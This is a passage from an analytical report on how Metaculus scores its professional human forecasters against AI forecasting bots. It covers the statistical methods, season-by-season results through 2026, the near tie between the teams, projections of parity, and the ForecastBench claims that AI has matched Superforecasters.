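In a group of three questions, each gets a weight of log₂(4) ÷ 4 = 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of six counts as about 2.4, and a group of 64 as about 6. The formula only makes sense for groups, since it would give a single question a weight of 0.5 when it should be 1. For a repeated question, Metaculus used a simpler rule, with a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time and so on.

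These weights noticeably changed the early rankings. One of Metaculus's own bots had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. It rose from 13th to 6th among the bots once those counted as 1.5 questions instead of three.

Metaculus still weights some of the bot-only questions, although its current FAQ gives no formula. Every question in the Pro comparison now has a weight of 1, so the bot-only weights can affect that comparison only by changing which bots are chosen for the team. In spring 2026, removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top. But Metaculus now draws the Pros' questions at random, so the comparison can include related questions at full weight. When it does, the statistical tests will somewhat overstate the certainty of the result.

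### Separating skill from luck

Metaculus uses a t-test to judge whether an average head-to-head score could easily have come from chance. The test divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the bots average −10 over 100 questions with a standard deviation of 50. The standard error is then 5, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −19.9 to −0.1. Because the interval just excludes zero, Metaculus would call the Pros' lead statistically significant. In the weighted version that Metaculus designed in 2024, the sum of the weights replaces the number of questions.

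Log scores don't fit this test perfectly, because occasional very bad forecasts give them more extreme values than a bell curve would. Metaculus therefore checked the test in 2024 against a bootstrap, which creates many new sets of scores, each the same size as the original, by drawing at random from the real scores and putting each one back before the next draw. Metaculus then counted how often the bot's total in these sets was above zero. More than 97.5% of the time would mean the bot was better than the Pros, and less than 2.5% would mean it was worse.

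The t-test and the bootstrap mostly agreed, but the t-test gave wider intervals. For one bot, the t-test interval ran from −14 to 28 and the bootstrap interval from −8 to 20. For a bot with only about five questions' worth of data, the t-test gave −115 to 130 and the bootstrap gave −4 to 10. Metaculus sensibly made the t-test its standard. Neither method can account for a kind of failure that didn't occur during the contest, and a bot that fails badly once in 200 questions may get through a contest of 100 without doing so.

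The published p-values also need to be read with care. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equal. The 2024 plan was for a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction. Later reports give one-sided p-values, which count only gaps in the Pros' favour and are half as large when the Pros are ahead.

These tests account for chance in which questions were asked, but not in which forecasters took part. A significant result would show that these ten Pros, combined in this way, were better than these ten bots on questions of this kind. Another ten Pros might do better or worse, and adding more questions would not show which.

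### AI on the human side

The Pros may be using AI themselves. Metaculus's general competition rules (2025) let human participants use AI tools as long as the final forecast reflects their own decisions and understanding. A contest can have its own rules, but the published methods for the Pro contests include no ban on AI. Metaculus wrote in 2026 that Pros use language models.

AI assistance could help forecasters substantially. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. Pros might gain less because they are already much better than ordinary forecasters.

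The contests therefore compare skilled people, using whatever tools they choose, with bots working alone. That is the right comparison for a client deciding whether to pay for Pros or rely on a bot. It can't show how good the Pros would be without AI, and Metaculus doesn't publish how much each of them uses it. To measure their accuracy without it, Metaculus would have to give the same questions to a group of Pros who had agreed not to use AI.

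## How have they done against AI bots?

The Pro team has outscored the bot team in every season for which Metaculus has published a comparison, but its lead shrank to almost zero in 2026. In the latest contest, held that summer, the bots averaged −0.26 points per question against the Pros, as Wilson reported on 1 December. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

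A year earlier the Pros had been far ahead. The table gives every season with a Pro comparison.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 | 84% |
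| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.94 | 99.7% |

The spring p-value is double the one-sided figure of 0.247 that Metaculus gives, and the summer interval is calculated from the score and its p-value.

The last column converts each score into probabilities. A score of −20 means that if the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%. From 2025 the column is only a rough guide, because the contests also included numeric questions.

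The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. That year's bots ran on much weaker models, and in the last quarter the bot "team" was a single bot instead of ten. The pro and bot teams were scored on the same 93 questions in April–June 2025 and the same 99 in spring 2026.

Autumn 2025 is missing from the table. Metaculus ran a bot contest with 134 entrants that season, but its later reports include no Pro comparison for it and give no reason. The bots made nearly all their progress during this gap, so the scores can't show whether it came gradually or in one jump.

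The bots gained 18.8 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. That is four times the standard error of the difference (about 4.7), too large a gain to be luck. Time limits don't explain it either, since by 2026 they favoured the Pros slightly more than before.

Better models and better software around them probably both helped the bots. Among outside bot makers who answered a survey, the ten with the best results in spring 2026 all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. But none of the 33 bot features Metaculus tested had a statistically significant link with scores after correcting for the number of tests. OpenAI has since replaced those GPT-5 models. Metaculus had scheduled the summer contest to start on 18 May and stop opening questions before September, so even the newest result describes the bots of mid-2026.

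### The near tie of spring 2026

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the average scores were almost equal because many of the bots' wins were larger.

A team can win most questions without being more accurate. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and one team forecasts 90% while the other forecasts 80%. The overconfident team wins 80% of the time, by about 12 points, and loses 20% of the time, by about 69, so it finishes about 4 points behind on average. The Pros may have been similarly overconfident in the spring, but the published scores don't show whether they were.

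Metaculus lists some of the bots' biggest wins from earlier seasons on its FutureEval page. One question asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a public forecasting contest in early 2025. The Pros had seen that two of the bots were in 277th and 299th place, and put the chance at 0.7%. The bots, which had failed to find their own rankings and were optimistic about AI progress, forecast 81%. A bot did finish in the top 100. Those forecasts give a head-to-head score of about +475, enough to move the average of a 99-question contest by nearly 5 points.

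In spring 2026, the bots trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 points on the 9 multiple-choice questions, but beat them by 3.5 points on 21 numeric questions with a continuous range. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions, 32.9 on multiple-choice questions and 23.2 on numeric questions.

Twenty-one questions are too few to establish the numeric result, and Metaculus gave no confidence interval because the scores didn't fit the usual assumptions. The result would be important if it were confirmed, since clients often want quantities. The nine multiple-choice questions are even weaker evidence.

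### Strong individuals, level teams

Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots individually on the 99 spring questions. Nine of the ten Pros had higher total scores than every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. With 173 bots and only ten Pros, the bots had many more chances for one of them to reach the top by luck, which makes the Pros' result more impressive.

Ranking by total score favours those who answered every question. The bot Preseen-Chestnut would have ranked fifth by average score, with 23.2 points, but it answered only 71 of the questions. The individual confidence intervals also overlap heavily.

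The teams could still finish nearly level because combining forecasts can cancel out individual mistakes. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and all ten Pros, having read one another's comments, forecast about 70%. Five bots working separately forecast 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Four of the five bots are worse than every Pro, but the bots' median is also 70%, so the two teams tie.

The spring data fit this explanation. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25, so combining the bots gained about 3 points. The Pros work as a team, so each one's forecast may already include much of what the others know, and combining their forecasts would then add less. Metaculus hasn't tested this directly.

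Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros. The Metaculus employee found the opposite with human volunteers, where the full crowd usually beat a handful of its best members. One likely reason is that many of the bots are weak. Another is that dozens of them are Metaculus's own and use the same prompt, so they may make the same mistakes.

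The Pros' individual lead over the bots shrank in the summer. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine.

### How large a gap could still be hidden?

The 95% interval for spring extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. Dividing that by 1.98, the multiplier for 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

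With that much variation, a contest would need a very large number of questions to confirm a lead of 1.25 points. If the Pros really were better by that amount, a contest of about 810 questions would have only an even chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance it would need:

(2.8 × 18.2 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 1,660 questions

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. At three seasons a year and about 100 shared questions a season, collecting enough questions would take five and a half years, and the bots would be quite different by then.

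The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Its standard error is about 3.2, so the data are compatible with a 6-point lead for either the Pros or the bots. Weighting the two 2026 seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. Either side could still be slightly better, but the results no longer fit a Pro lead as large as the one in 2025.

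A one-point gap on short-range questions like these hardly matters to most clients, who would probably care more about price and the quality of the explanation.

### Why Metaculus projected parity for 2027

In May 2026, before analysing the spring season, Metaculus estimated that the best AI model was still about 16 points behind the Pros. It projected that AI would catch up around June 2027.

That estimate came from the FutureEval leaderboard of simple bots. Each bot searches the internet, gives its model a prompt of about 30 lines, collects five forecasts and submits the combined result. The prompt instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how either outcome might happen.

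Metaculus plots each model's score against its release date and fits a trend to the models that set new records. The best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a gap of 16 points would close in about 18 months, or by roughly June 2027 if counted from the release of the leading models in late 2025.

The bots that nearly tied with the Pros were much more elaborate. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot contest, runs several kinds of research in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines multiple runs. In autumn 2025, the top five elaborate bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The best simple bot finished 18th in the spring contest. The Pros then faced the combined forecast of ten of the strongest bots. These gains can't be added up exactly because the leaderboard and the team contest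 use different scales, but they explain much of the difference.

The Metaculus Cup, a public contest open to people and bots, shows a similar gap between simple and elaborate bots. In spring 2026 a simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd, a little below the middle, against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. An elaborate bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the same Cup.

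The projection also assumes that progress continues in a straight line. A similar projection for ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, estimated that AI would match Superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The benchmark's operators announced in July 2026, four months before the central date, that AI had likely done so.

The leaderboard also gives some evidence on whether Pros are more accurate than the free Community Prediction. In a version whose newest models date from late 2025, the top two scores are 36.0 and 22.4, apparently for the Pros and the Community Prediction, and the best simple bot has 19.5. If those labels are right, the Pros were about 14 points ahead of the Community Prediction, which was only 3 points ahead of the best bot. This makes a stronger case for paying Pros than the employee's analysis of small groups did. But the Pros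 and the public may not have answered the same questions. If they didn't, the comparison depends on how well the scoring method adjusts for difficulty.

### The claim that AI has caught up with Superforecasters

Alexander (2026) went further than the Metaculus results in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as evidence.

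The ForecastBench result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the Superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41), and so were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the Superforecasters on the market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

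These p-values mean that the benchmark did not detect a difference, but they don't show that the two sides are equal. A more basic weakness is that the Superforecasters last gave forecasts for the comparison in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time, and planned a new round with Superforecasters for autumn 2026.

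Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that a new round would "merely reset the clock", since the human forecasts would start to age again. That is a fair criticism of a benchmark that compares new AI systems with old human forecasts. But a new round would at least compare humans directly with AI systems that answered the same questions at the same time, as Hatch had asked.

Another difficulty with the market questions is that forecasters can copy the market price when they are shown it. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, compared 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the prices they had been shown and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. If humans and AI systems both stay close to a price they can see, their scores will be similar even if one side is better at forecasting from scratch.

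Metaculus's private contests on live questions largely avoid both problems. They also provide a rough check on the ForecastBench leader. A bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, averaged 17.4 points on the shared spring questions, below all ten Pros, who averaged between 18.6 and 25.3. The gap between cassi and the lowest-scoring Pro could easily be due to chance, and the company may have entered different versions of its system in the two competitions.

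Good Judgment cited the Pros' record as evidence for human forecasters, repeating Metaculus's statement that they had led the AI systems "by a large margin". That was reasonable for the earlier seasons, but in September *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring's near tie. The best evidence from identical live questions now suggests that the top bots, combined, forecast about as well as a team of Pros. Whether the same holds for Superforecasters depends on how the Pros compare with them, and nobody has published that comparison.

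In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who has been both a Pro and a Superforecaster, recalled writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 de Neufville thought they were close. At that point, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville was by then working with Preseen, and so had a commercial connection to one of the competitors, but still described such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. The Cup's scoring gives some grounds for that caution, because it rewards forecasting early and keeping forecasts up to date, which is easier for a program than for a person with a job.
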